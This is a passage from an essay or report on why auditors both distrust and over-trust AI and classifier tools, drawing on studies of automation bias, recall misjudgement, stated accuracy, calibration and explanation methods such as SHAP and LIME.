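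Concern for their reputation with colleagues also gives auditors a reason to prefer traditional methods. The Journal of Accountancy describes two experiments in which audit partners and managers with experience of reviewing other teams' audits assessed a hypothetical audit that used either data analytics or traditional methods. They rated the analytics version lower in quality, even though it provided the same level of assurance. The likely reason is the "effort heuristic", the habit of judging quality by how much work seems to have gone into something. A team that expects this reaction may repeat a tool's work by hand to look diligent.

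A similar problem can arise within the team. Brazel's later research, in NC State's *Study* (2026), finds that managers question the work a senior auditor does alone if the senior has a history of consulting technology specialists. Auditors who want to be taken seriously may therefore avoid asking for help with a tool, even when help would show that the tool is unsuitable.

### Whether auditors lose their skills

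Each of these experiments examines a single decision. Over several years, auditors may rely on tools more because they can no longer do the work without them. For *AI Use in Auditing*, Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people about this danger: seven audit partners, four auditors or managers, two technology specialists and a leader from a professional organisation. Most worked for one of the four largest firms.

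They asked about deskilling. Experienced auditors can forget skills they no longer practise, and new ones may never learn them. They also asked about complacency, where people stop monitoring a system because they think too highly of it, and about the "illusion of competence", where someone mistakes being able to operate a tool for being able to do the audit work.

The interviewees were aware of these risks and thought their firms could manage them. They said firms give AI tools narrow tasks, control where staff use them and train junior auditors. Use is generally optional, although a manager who doesn't use a tool may have to explain why. One partner said neither people nor AI would ever be completely accurate, so the process needed both AI and manual checks. Seethamraju and Hecimovic nevertheless concluded that the tools could erode deeper expertise, and that early-career auditors were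 most at risk of the illusion of competence. Interviewees also told them that auditors lose interest in mundane tasks once a tool can do them, and eventually lose the ability to do them.

The interviews are useful for learning what firms say they do, but they are weak evidence that these precautions work. Half of the interviewees were partners, who have reason to describe their firm's precautions favourably, and nobody tested whether the junior auditors could still do the work. Seethamraju and Hecimovic do cite an older experiment in which novices who had to explore on their own found more weaknesses in a company's controls than those who relied on a system.

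Lost skills would make the other problems worse and leave the firm more dependent on the tool. Earlier we supposed that an auditor wrongly clears a third of the bad entries that a tool correctly flags. An auditor who has never gone through journals by hand might clear more, and would be less able to notice that the tool is missing a common kind of error.

In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, a registered proposal without results, Holmstrom and Peters predict that auditors who hand a task to generative AI will be less motivated afterwards and make poorer judgements on the next task, even if the AI did the first one well. Auditors would either work on a bank's loan-loss allowance themselves or prompt an AI system to do it. One experiment would measure junior auditors' motivation. The other would measure the quality of more senior auditors'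 judgement on a later task, and test whether reminding them of their own reasons for doing the work helps.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies asked auditors how accurate they thought a tool was and compared their answers with its measured accuracy, which would be the most direct way to find out whether they overestimate it. The studies recorded what auditors decided, which is indirect evidence of what they believed.

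Such a study would not be hard to run. Researchers could take a classifier with known precision and recall on a set of labelled journals, let auditors work with it for a day, and then ask them how many of its flags were right and what share of the bad entries it found. I expect the auditors would answer the first question much more accurately, because they never see the entries the tool missed.

In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla studied participants who were not auditors. They varied the accuracy rate of an adviser, who was either a person or an algorithm. A high but imperfect rate increased reliance on the human adviser more than on the algorithm, especially when the decision concerned what to report in the accounts rather than how to run the business. So telling auditors a tool's true accuracy may not be enough to bring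 their reliance into line with it.

Surveys do not fill the gap either. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* covers a survey in which 26% of executives also said that AI errors had reached the board or people outside the company. The two answers are compatible, because a tool that is right 99% of the time will still produce an embarrassing error eventually. Nor do they show overconfidence, since executives who say they trust AI have not said how often they expect it to be wrong.

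There is little research on the whole subject. Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Munoko (2022), in *The Effects of Person-Specific, Task, and Environmental Factors on Digital Transformation*, found only 36 articles on digital transformation in external audit from 2000 to 2021, including surveys, interviews and purely conceptual papers as well as experiments.

### How auditors can do both

Auditors can be averse to algorithms and also over-trust them, because relying on a tool requires different things in different tasks. At Heartland, relying on the AI system meant arguing with the client's managers over an adjustment they opposed. With a tool that sorts journal entries, relying on it mostly means leaving the unflagged entries alone, which takes no effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment outside auditing with a similar result, in which participants were less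 likely to correct an AI system's mistakes if doing so took extra work.

Auditors mostly have an incentive to accept the client's figures, and each of these mistakes made them more likely to do so. The Heartland auditors gave less weight to an AI system that brought unwelcome news. The auditors in the goodwill study were swayed by a tool's reputation when it helped them reach a welcome conclusion. Auditors who ignored false alarms or an inherited red flag avoided an investigation. Whether we call these mistakes aversion or over-trust, the danger to investors is that a misstatement stays in the accounts.

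An auditor's personal stakes can reverse this. In the goodwill study, having a partner who worried about missed misstatements apparently cancelled the effect of the tool's reputation. The reviewers who preferred traditional audits also put pressure on auditors to do too much work by hand.

Convenience cannot be the whole explanation, though. When Heartland relied on its loan officers' judgement, auditors accepted the AI system's unwelcome evidence almost as fully as the specialists'. Siding with the bank would have been just as convenient, but its evidence looked weaker, so they could not justify doing so. The experiments on self-protection suggest another motive, since those auditors discounted AI when they felt insecure about their own skills.

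The Heartland experiment could have separated these motives if some auditors had received AI evidence that agreed with the bank. Discounting that evidence too would suggest an aversion to AI in general, while readily accepting it would suggest an aversion only to bad news from AI. As far as I can tell, this is the most important experiment missing from these studies, because the two results call for opposite remedies. A firm whose auditors distrust all AI evidence needs to persuade them to trust it more, but doing so would make things worse at a firm whose auditors believe AI only when it agrees with the client.

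An auditor can rely on the same tool both too much and too little. The journal classifier from earlier flags 1,045 entries, of which 45 are bad, and misses another 5 bad entries. Suppose an auditor is tired of false alarms and clears half of the flags without looking. She then signs off the other 98,955 entries because the tool did not flag them. Even if every check she does make is correct, she will find only about 22 or 23 of the 50 bad entries. She would probably tell a researcher that she doesn't trust the tool, even though she relied on it for every entry it didn't flag.

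## Why do professionals expect more accuracy than they get?

The auditing experiments measured how much people relied on a tool, but not how accurate they thought it was. The closest direct measurement is of lawyers, who greatly overestimated how much a document search had found. They could see what the search returned but not what it had missed, and auditors are usually in the same position. Sales claims, misleading percentages and the effort of checking make the problem worse.

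### The lawyers who had found a fifth of the documents

In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) tested STAIRS, an IBM program that finds every document containing chosen words or combinations of words. They tested it with two lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit. Two paralegals used it to search the case file, which contained almost 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages.

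The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the documents relevant to each question. They read what the paralegals found and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. The search for a question ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory, meaning the lawyer judged that they included more than 75% of the relevant documents.

On average, they included 20%. Of the 40 questions for which Blair and Maron measured recall, only one reached the target.

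To estimate recall, the researchers took random samples from parts of the file that the searches had not returned but that probably contained relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from. True recall may have been lower than 20%, because the samples left out much of the file.

Precision was much better, at 79%. At these rates, if 100 documents are relevant to a question, the lawyer receives about 25 documents, 20 of them relevant. A lawyer who believes that those 20 are more than 75% of the relevant documents must think that fewer than 7 are missing, when 80 are.

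Blair and Maron looked for signs that the lawyers had mistaken precision for recall. Precision averaged 85% when a lawyer accepted the first batch of documents, compared with 79% overall, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Blair and Maron's explanation is that the lawyers could recognise a relevant document when they saw one, but could not remember everything the search should have found in 350,000 pages.

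The searches failed largely because people describe the same thing in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident. People critical of what had happened called it an "accident", but those who might have been to blame tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". Auditors have the same problem, because a manager who posts a fraudulent entry also chooses its description.

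A modern language model would probably connect an "unfortunate situation" with an accident, so the 20% is weak evidence about the recall of current tools. The study also covers only one lawsuit and two lawyers, and nobody asked them for a written estimate of recall. But the lawyers' reason for not noticing the problem applies to any tool that shows users only the items it selects. Finding the true recall took six months and cost almost half a million dollars, and few users would spend that much time or money.

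### Auditors see few of their tools' misses

People can judge a tool's accuracy well if they see its results. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) describes earlier experiments in which users looked for faulty items on a simulated production line with help from an automated system. The users received feedback as they worked and came to perceive the system's accuracy correctly.

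Auditors rarely get such feedback on misses. A missed fraud may come out years later or never, because someone is working to keep it hidden. Even if it comes out, the auditor may have changed jobs and the firm may have replaced the tool.

The effect on an auditor's impression of a tool can be large. Suppose an auditor uses a classifier on ten clients, each with 50 bad entries, and recognises every correct flag. Suppose also that one in ten of the missed entries eventually comes to light:

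| True recall | Bad entries flagged | Bad entries missed | Misses that come to light | Recall as the auditor sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 450 | 50 | 5 | 99% |
| 50% | 250 | 250 | 25 | 91% |

Judging by experience alone, the auditor would think that the tool with 50% recall catches nine bad entries in ten.

A quick spot check would not correct this impression. In the earlier journal example, the tool left 98,955 entries unflagged, of which 5 were bad. An auditor who checks 60 of the unflagged entries at random has a 99.7% chance of finding no bad ones. If the tool's recall were only 50%, the chance would still be 98.5%.

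Users can also overlook visible errors. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) cites research in which people without expertise often accepted incorrect labels as valid, so they perceived the system as more accurate than it was. An auditor who knows the client's business should catch more of these errors, but may not if the classification looks plausible and the deadline is close.

### The effect of a stated accuracy figure

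An auditor who has seen few of a tool's misses may rely on the accuracy figure in the sales material. Yin and colleagues tested how such figures affect non-experts by asking 1,994 people recruited online to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. Each person made 40 predictions. After each one, they saw a model's prediction and could switch to it.

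The researchers told some people that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data and gave the rest no figure, but everyone saw the same predictions. Those who were told 90% or 95% followed the model more often than those who were told a lower figure or none.

Halfway through, everyone saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%. After that, the stated figure had a smaller effect. Before the feedback, it accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, compared with about 1% afterwards.

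People who had been told the model was 90% or 95% accurate agreed with it more often after learning that it had scored only 80%. This is probably because they compared the model with themselves, and only 3% of participants had done at least as well. An auditor may likewise be impressed by a tool that sorts journals better than a tired junior can, even if it is much less accurate than advertised. The tool's better performance is a good reason to prefer it to the junior, but not to assume that the entries it leaves unflagged are clean.

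Seeing a tool perform badly reduces the influence of a false accuracy claim but does not necessarily remove it. In a second experiment, with 757 people, Yin and colleagues used a model that scored only 55% in the first half. Once people had seen that score, it made no detectable difference whether they had originally been told its accuracy was 60% or 90%. But in a third experiment, with 1,042 people, those who had been told 90% still followed the model more than those who had been told 50% after it scored 55%.

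The participants were laypeople making predictions with little at stake. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no difference, but the prospect of a lawsuit might. They also got much better feedback than auditors do, because it counted every error. Auditors are probably more like the participants in the first half, who had only the stated figure to rely on.

Even a low stated accuracy can increase trust in a model. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports experiments in which people tried to detect deception with a model's help. They trusted the model more when the researchers stated its accuracy, even if it was only 50%. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the 50% as the number of cases the model gets right out of a given total.

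### Forgetting how rare bad entries are

Frequencies may also help people avoid ignoring the base rate and mistaking a tool's accuracy for its precision. For the journal tool, "of 1,045 flagged entries, 45 are bad" is much harder to misread than "99% accurate". The evidence is indirect, though, because the deception experiment used frequencies to explain overall accuracy, not the precision of a tool that looks for rare items.

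An auditor who checks a few dozen flags will soon stop overestimating precision, but may then wrongly conclude that the tool is too sensitive and so must be catching nearly every bad entry. A tool can raise 1,000 false alarms and still miss half of the bad entries.

Users seem to care about misses. Yin and colleagues cite a survey about four hypothetical uses of classifiers, where people tended to give recall more weight than precision when judging whether performance was acceptable. Sellers usually quote accuracy instead. If buyers treat that figure as a rough estimate of recall, the tool will seem much better than it is.

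### Scores that look like probabilities

A classifier's score can suggest more certainty than it should. The radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, warns that an output of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. Developers can calibrate scores to match the real chances. An auditor needs calibrated scores to set a threshold based on the cost of errors, but calibration may not change how people use a tool.

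Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested this with 150 people who saw rain forecasts and 175 who played loan officers. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the outcome after each one. The forecast group said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. The loan group said how likely they were to approve an application, then saw the model's estimate of how likely the borrower was to repay and could change their answer.

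Calibration greatly improved the scores. For rain, it cut the average gap between the stated probability and how often it rained from about 9 percentage points to less than 1. But it had almost no effect on how much people said they trusted the model, or on how closely their decisions followed its predictions. This is unsurprising, since nobody could reliably notice a 9-point gap in 20 cases.

The researchers then allowed for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a theory of how people make risky choices, we treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The formula for the perceived probability *w* of a stated probability *p* is:

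*w*(*p*) = *p*<sup>γ</sup> / (*p*<sup>γ</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>γ</sup>)<sup>1/γ</sup>

Nizri and colleagues set γ at 0.71, a value estimated from American survey data. At that value, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 4% like about 9%. When they changed the displayed scores to cancel out this distortion, people's decisions followed the model's predictions more closely.

That is a doubtful remedy for auditors. People who follow a model more closely don't necessarily make better decisions, and the corrected scores are no longer true probabilities. A journal entry with a 4% chance of being bad would get a corrected score of about 1%. At the costs used earlier, checking stops being worthwhile at roughly 1%, so an auditor who took the score literally might skip an entry that was well worth checking.

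People may trust a model too much even when they are told it is unsure. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults to compare the sizes of crowds and identify similar-looking animals. People trusted wrong recommendations even on tasks they usually got right, and even when information showed that the system was not confident. The researchers tried four kinds of information about the system, and all four increased trust in its recommendations.

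### Fluent text

Another possible cause is that language models can state a weak conclusion in confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent language makes people accept wrong answers more readily, but found no study that had tested this directly.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists assessed breast images alongside a language model's risk estimates, some of which were wrong. When the estimate was wrong but they classified the image correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the estimate 19.4% of the time. The reverse, a wrong classification with the right plan, happened in only 4.3% of assessments. An auditor could similarly read a contract correctly and still let a low risk score decide how much testing to do. The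 study doesn't show that the language model's fluency caused the effect, since a bare number from an ordinary classifier might have done the same.

Doctors in real clinics may be more independent. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments by training a classifier to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The classifier did little better than chance. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a serious mistake by the chatbot.

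### Sellers and employers

IBM's search system was promoted as easy to use without sophisticated training. Two well-known earlier studies had also reported favourably on searching full text by computer, but Blair and Maron point out that both used fewer than 1,000 documents. The lawyers had no particular reason to know that recall tends to fall as a file grows. Broad searches of a large file return too many documents to read, and each word that a user adds to narrow the search excludes some relevant ones.

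Vendors' claims have therefore long failed in independent tests, as they did with Workado's detector and Epic's first sepsis model. Pesapane gives another medical example, in which American hospitals widely adopted computer-aided detection for mammograms, with regulatory approval and insurance payments. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit. A buyer could reasonably have taken approval and wide use as signs that the software worked.

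Many people expect a lot from automation before any seller speaks to them. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an experiment in which most participants expected an automated aid to do far better than a human one. Participants also trusted the aid more after being told why it might make mistakes, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. A seller who is frank about a tool's weaknesses may therefore win more trust than the tool deserves. The goodwill experiment showed that a reputation for sophistication can have a similar effect.

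Employers can increase reliance on a tool without changing anyone's opinion of it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools were good at predicting behaviour. They still preferred to use the tools because this reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. An auditor may likewise reason that nobody will blame her for missing a fraud if she used the tool her firm approved.

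### Automation bias in practice

Once people have a tool's answer, they may stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output without enough checking. It can lead to errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the tool gave no warning.

Jovchevski and colleagues describe a flight-simulator experiment from 1992 in which an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters did so, despite contradictory instrument readings. With a traditional checklist, only a quarter made that mistake.

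In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists in 2023 to rate 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
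|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The gap between the columns probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it compares them with correct suggestions rather than with unaided reading, and some of the gap may be the benefit of a correct suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying these figures to ordinary practice, since the AI system was not real.

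*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared reading with a real commercial AI system to unaided reading. Ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again with AI six weeks later. In the 14 cancer cases that the AI missed, the readers' median recall fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

The readers did better on the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged. Their median specificity on these cases rose from 21% to 39%, so they did not simply do what the AI suggested. They may have marked fewer suspicious areas of any kind the second time, which would both lower recall and raise specificity. Everyone read without AI first, so the experiment can't rule out other changes between the two rounds. The researchers also chose the cases so that the AI was wrong in almost half of them.

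In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). On scans that triggered a false alarm from the AI, inexperienced readers reported no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the false alarm. Very experienced readers reported none in 19 of 30 readings either way. Experience seems to protect people better against false alarms than against misses, though the groups in all these studies are small.

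A tool can cause these errors and still be worth using. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, and had a higher average AUC with AI than without it. The wrong outputs misled some radiologists, but this harm was smaller than the benefit from the correct outputs.

People's attitudes to AI matter as well as their experience. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or made by AI. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from humans or from an AI system, that was right only half of the time, no better than chance. Among people who thought the guidance came from AI, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from AI-made ones. General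 trust in people made no difference for those who thought the guidance came from humans.

The researchers measured these attitudes rather than assigning them, so something else about AI enthusiasts may explain the result. Still, an audit firm should be wary of letting its most enthusiastic users decide whether a tool works, because they may be the least likely to notice when it doesn't.

### Inattention, saved effort or misplaced trust

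Researchers disagree about what causes automation bias, and the remedy depends on the cause. One view is that people are overloaded and stop paying attention. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, cites earlier work that found mental overload to be the main obstacle to checking a tool properly. If so, firms should give staff more time and fewer false alarms.

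The eye-tracking data from the breast-screening study offer only modest support for this view. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers fixed their eyes on a point 0.44 times per second when viewing cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 0.47 without AI. This rate fell by about 6%, while recall fell by almost half. The measure is crude because it doesn't show whether readers looked at the tumour itself, but it suggests that many looked at the images about as much as before and reached a different conclusion.

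People may also rely on the tool's answer to save effort. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a simulation in which 120 medical students prescribed drugs with software that sometimes gave wrong advice. They made more errors than students without the software, partly because they looked up less of the information that would have exposed the bad advice.

Saving effort is often sensible. In the journal example, an unflagged entry has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being bad. If a miss costs £5,000, checking one unflagged entry saves 25p on average but costs £50, so no reasonable auditor would check them all. On this view, the remedy is to make checking cheaper or give people more reason to do it. Dratsch told RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that automation bias may decrease if users feel accountable for their own decisions.

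A third view is that people trust the tool too much, even after considering the evidence against it. In an experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, 28 pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, they replaced their own assessment with the AI's, which made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. Time pressure did not make them defer more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

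These pathologists had already done the work, so inattention and laziness don't explain their mistakes. Deferring may still have been reasonable if they were unsure of their own estimates and the AI had usually been right. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that the system's actual performance matters, not how confident the user feels. That is a fair standard for over-trust, but this experiment can't show whether the pathologists over-trusted the AI, because chance could easily produce a split of 38 to 29.

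Their other example is more convincing. In a game about whether to cooperate with a stranger, some people judged the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, based on the stranger's record. Only 6% of them cooperated without advice, but 44% did when an AI system advised it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

If misplaced trust is the cause, more time won't help, and neither will Pesapane's sensible rule that doctors should form their own opinion before looking at the AI's, because the pathologists had already done that. Users need to know how often the tool is wrong on their task. Jovchevski and colleagues also propose design features that interrupt users and prompt them to reconsider. Explanations of how the tool reached its answer are less promising, because Romeo and Conti found that they often fail to improve decisions and can even strengthen misplaced trust,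 especially among less experienced staff who know little about AI.

Correcting a tool's errors may work better than explaining them, but the evidence is very weak. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates both how much a user trusts it and how much trust it deserves. In 15 sessions, they observed six corrections while users trusted the chatbot too much, and each one narrowed the gap between the two estimates. But users trusted the chatbot too little at the start of every session, so it was a poor test of people who expect too much from the outset. The gap can also narrow because the estimate of deserved trust rises, without the user becoming any more careful.

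None of the three views fully fits the auditor's situation. Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if the user had access to evidence that contradicted the tool. The pilots had their instruments and the radiologists had the images, but an auditor with 98,955 unflagged entries may have nothing that points to the five bad ones. She could be alert, diligent and sceptical by nature, and still not know how many bad entries the tool had missed.

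## What must an auditor know to use a classifier without seeing inside it?

The auditor with 98,955 unflagged entries needs to know how often her classifier fails to flag a bad entry. She can learn that from tests, without knowing how the classifier works inside. Using a classifier only through its inputs and outputs is called black-box use, and it takes different skills from building one.

An auditor has to decide whether a finished classifier suits the client and how far to rely on its results. This takes some arithmetic, but mostly knowledge of auditing and of the client. The builder is responsible for choosing the model's inputs and learning method, adjusting the settings and working out why the model fails.

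### What the user has to be able to do

The auditor should be able to state what the tool's score measures. A tool sold as measuring "invoice risk" may have been trained on invoices that clients' staff later corrected. If so, its score estimates how closely a new invoice resembles those. An invoice for consulting work that nobody did can have flawless paperwork, so staff would have had no reason to correct one like it, and the tool will probably give it a low score.

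An auditor also has to check that the data are complete and in the expected form, because many classifiers will score whatever they receive. Suppose a client's trade receivables rose from £4.0 million to £5.6 million over the year, but the journals in the file add only £1.3 million. Entries with a net value of £0.3 million are missing, and the classifier hasn't scored them. Checking totals won't reveal a wrong date format. If the software is set to American dates, it will read 04/12 as 12 April, and an entry from 4 December will drop out of the year-end period.

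Reading a confusion matrix protects the auditor from misunderstanding a single percentage. Say a vendor tests a tool on 1,000 contracts, of which 50 contain an unusual refund term, and it flags 60 contracts, 45 of them correctly. The vendor could quote the tool's recall, 90%, or its precision, 75%. The auditor then has to adjust for how common the term is in her own client's contracts. The tool wrongly flagged 15 of the 950 ordinary contracts, or 1.6%. If only 5 of the client's 1,000 contracts contain the term, then at the same error rates she should expect four or five correct flags and about 16 wrong ones, a precision of about 22%.

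Those estimates hold only if the client's contracts are similar enough to those in the vendor's test. The auditor can ask which industries, years and accounting systems the test covered, and compare the share of contracts flagged in the test with the share flagged at the client. If the tool flagged 6% of contracts in the test but 30% of the client's, either the client is much riskier or the tool doesn't suit its contracts. Reading a few of the flagged contracts should help the auditor tell which.

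An auditor who knows the business can recognise some output as senseless. For example, the classifier may give every entry the same score, or rate identical rent payments as risky in March and safe in April. The auditor can also change one input and see how the score changes. If raising an amount from £900 to £900,000 makes the classifier rate an entry as safer, she should ask why before using any of the scores.

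Finally, the auditor needs to know when to call a specialist. Good reasons include totals that don't reconcile, scores that nobody can explain, and a new version of the tool. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) describes a pet-care start-up that retrained its model each time it collected more data and found that performance sometimes dropped unpredictably. Brazel's research on audit teams found that managers may question the work of seniors who have often consulted specialists, so firms should write down when to call one, to make asking for help routine.

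### How non-experts judge their own models

People without training in machine learning often skip these checks. *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* (Yang, Suh and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with 14 people who were building models without a degree in machine learning, statistics or mathematics, interviews with 10 professional consultants, and a survey of 98 other non-experts.

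Almost all the non-experts judged their models by percentage accuracy alone, and some put a model into use once that figure looked good. They showed no concern about how it would perform on new data. No interviewee doubted that their model was valid.

The consultants were much warier. They spent up to two months working out what a model should predict and whether the prediction would be useful. They set checkpoints to look for faulty data and watched a new model for weeks after launch.

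Most of the non-experts were trained software engineers, so knowing how to code evidently did not keep them from over-trusting the classifier. Auditors who take a programming course may likewise still accept the accuracy figure at face value.

An audit firm needs its tools to work at clients whose data the developer has never seen. Some models don't need to work on unfamiliar data. One developer trained a model to recognise household sounds, such as the ding of his microwave. It worked well only in his own home, which was all he needed.

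Yang and colleagues suggest that people choose test cases by hand before they build a model. Non-experts tend to pick only positive examples, so the software should prompt them to add negative ones. Similarly, before running a tool she has bought, an auditor could pick 20 entries she understands well, including some odd but honest ones, and write down what she expects. Twenty entries are far too few to measure recall, but they may reveal that the tool does something other than what she thought. The researchers did not test their suggestion, and an auditor using a tool that specialists have approved already has some protection that these non-experts lacked.

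### What SHAP and LIME show

Another remedy is to have software explain each result. Two popular methods, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), estimate which inputs influenced the model's output for a particular item.

SHAP divides the credit for a score among the inputs. Take a model that gives an average journal entry a score of 0.10. A late posting time alone would raise the score to 0.30, an unusual account alone would raise it to 0.20, and the two together raise it to 0.70. The credit for each input depends on which one we add first:

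| Order | Credit to late posting | Credit to unusual account |
|---|---|---|
| Late posting first | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Unusual account first | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 |

SHAP reports the averages, which add up to the full rise of 0.60. With many inputs there are too many orders to try, so the software often has to estimate the averages.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the entry, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula approximates how the model behaves for entries close to the original.

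Neither method shows whether the entry is wrong. Late posting may have raised the score because late entries are riskier, or because someone mislabelled the night shift's entries in the training data. SHAP would attribute the same share of the score to late posting in both cases.

The usual explanation methods also don't suit every audit tool. In *XAI in the Audit Domain*, Gnoss, Schultz and Tropmann-Frick look for unusual journal entries with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress entries and rebuild them. It detects unusual entries by how badly it rebuilds them. The researchers consider the usual methods unsuitable for this kind of model and propose another.

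Even a perfect explanation of each flag would not show an auditor what the tool missed. An auditor might read the explanations for 1,045 flagged entries, but the misses are among the other 98,955, and nobody will read that many explanations of why an entry looks normal.

### Data scientists misread the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether professionals could use explanations to find faults. They gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted people's incomes, a tutorial, and charts from one of two explanation tools. They had planted or identified six common problems. For one of these, they had changed the recorded age of some high earners to 38, the average age, as poorly written software might do when ages are missing. The model therefore treated being 38 as a strong sign of a high income.

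Only 4 of the 11 participants noticed anything odd about age, and on average they found 2.5 of the six problems. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at age 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it." An auditor could make the same mistake if software had replaced missing posting times with the average, say 14:10, and the chart then showed that entries posted at that time were risky.

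The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half of them saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to use it. Overall, about two thirds of participants thought the model was ready. Fewer than 6% could accurately explain the scores on any of the charts, and about half didn't understand them at all.

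People with more experience read the charts more accurately and had less confidence in the model, though experience accounted for only about 7% of the variation in confidence.

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment with 119 practitioners, some of whom had explanation tools. Those with the tools spent a fifth as much time on the task as those without, and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. They seem to have stopped looking because they had the tools' charts.

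### Do explanations improve decisions?

An auditor might misread a chart and still make better decisions with it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 people recruited online. Participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law-school admission test, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the advice and the system's confidence in it, and others also saw an explanation.

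On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI system 84%. People who saw the system's advice and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of the advice were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on the other tasks either.

The explanations generally made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, so gains on correct advice roughly cancelled losses on wrong advice. On book reviews, however, explaining the system's wrong answers improved people's accuracy by about 5%. Most of the system's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, so people may have learned to distrust it.

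Bansal and colleagues also explain that earlier studies found that explanations helped because the AI system was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time and the system 87%, so anything that made people agree with the system would raise their score. An explanation that merely persuades people would look as good in such a study as one that helps them think.

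More recent results are mostly similar. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 experiment, found that explanations raised the share of decisions in which people relied on advice appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The improvement must therefore have come from people following correct advice more often.

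Written explanations may be especially persuasive when the advice is to do nothing. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 new ideas. Some evaluators had no AI advice, some had recommendations alone, and some had recommendations with written reasons. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the written reasons made evaluators particularly likely to follow advice to reject an idea, so they turned down more good ones. An audit tool built on a language model could likewise write a plausible reason for clearing any entry.

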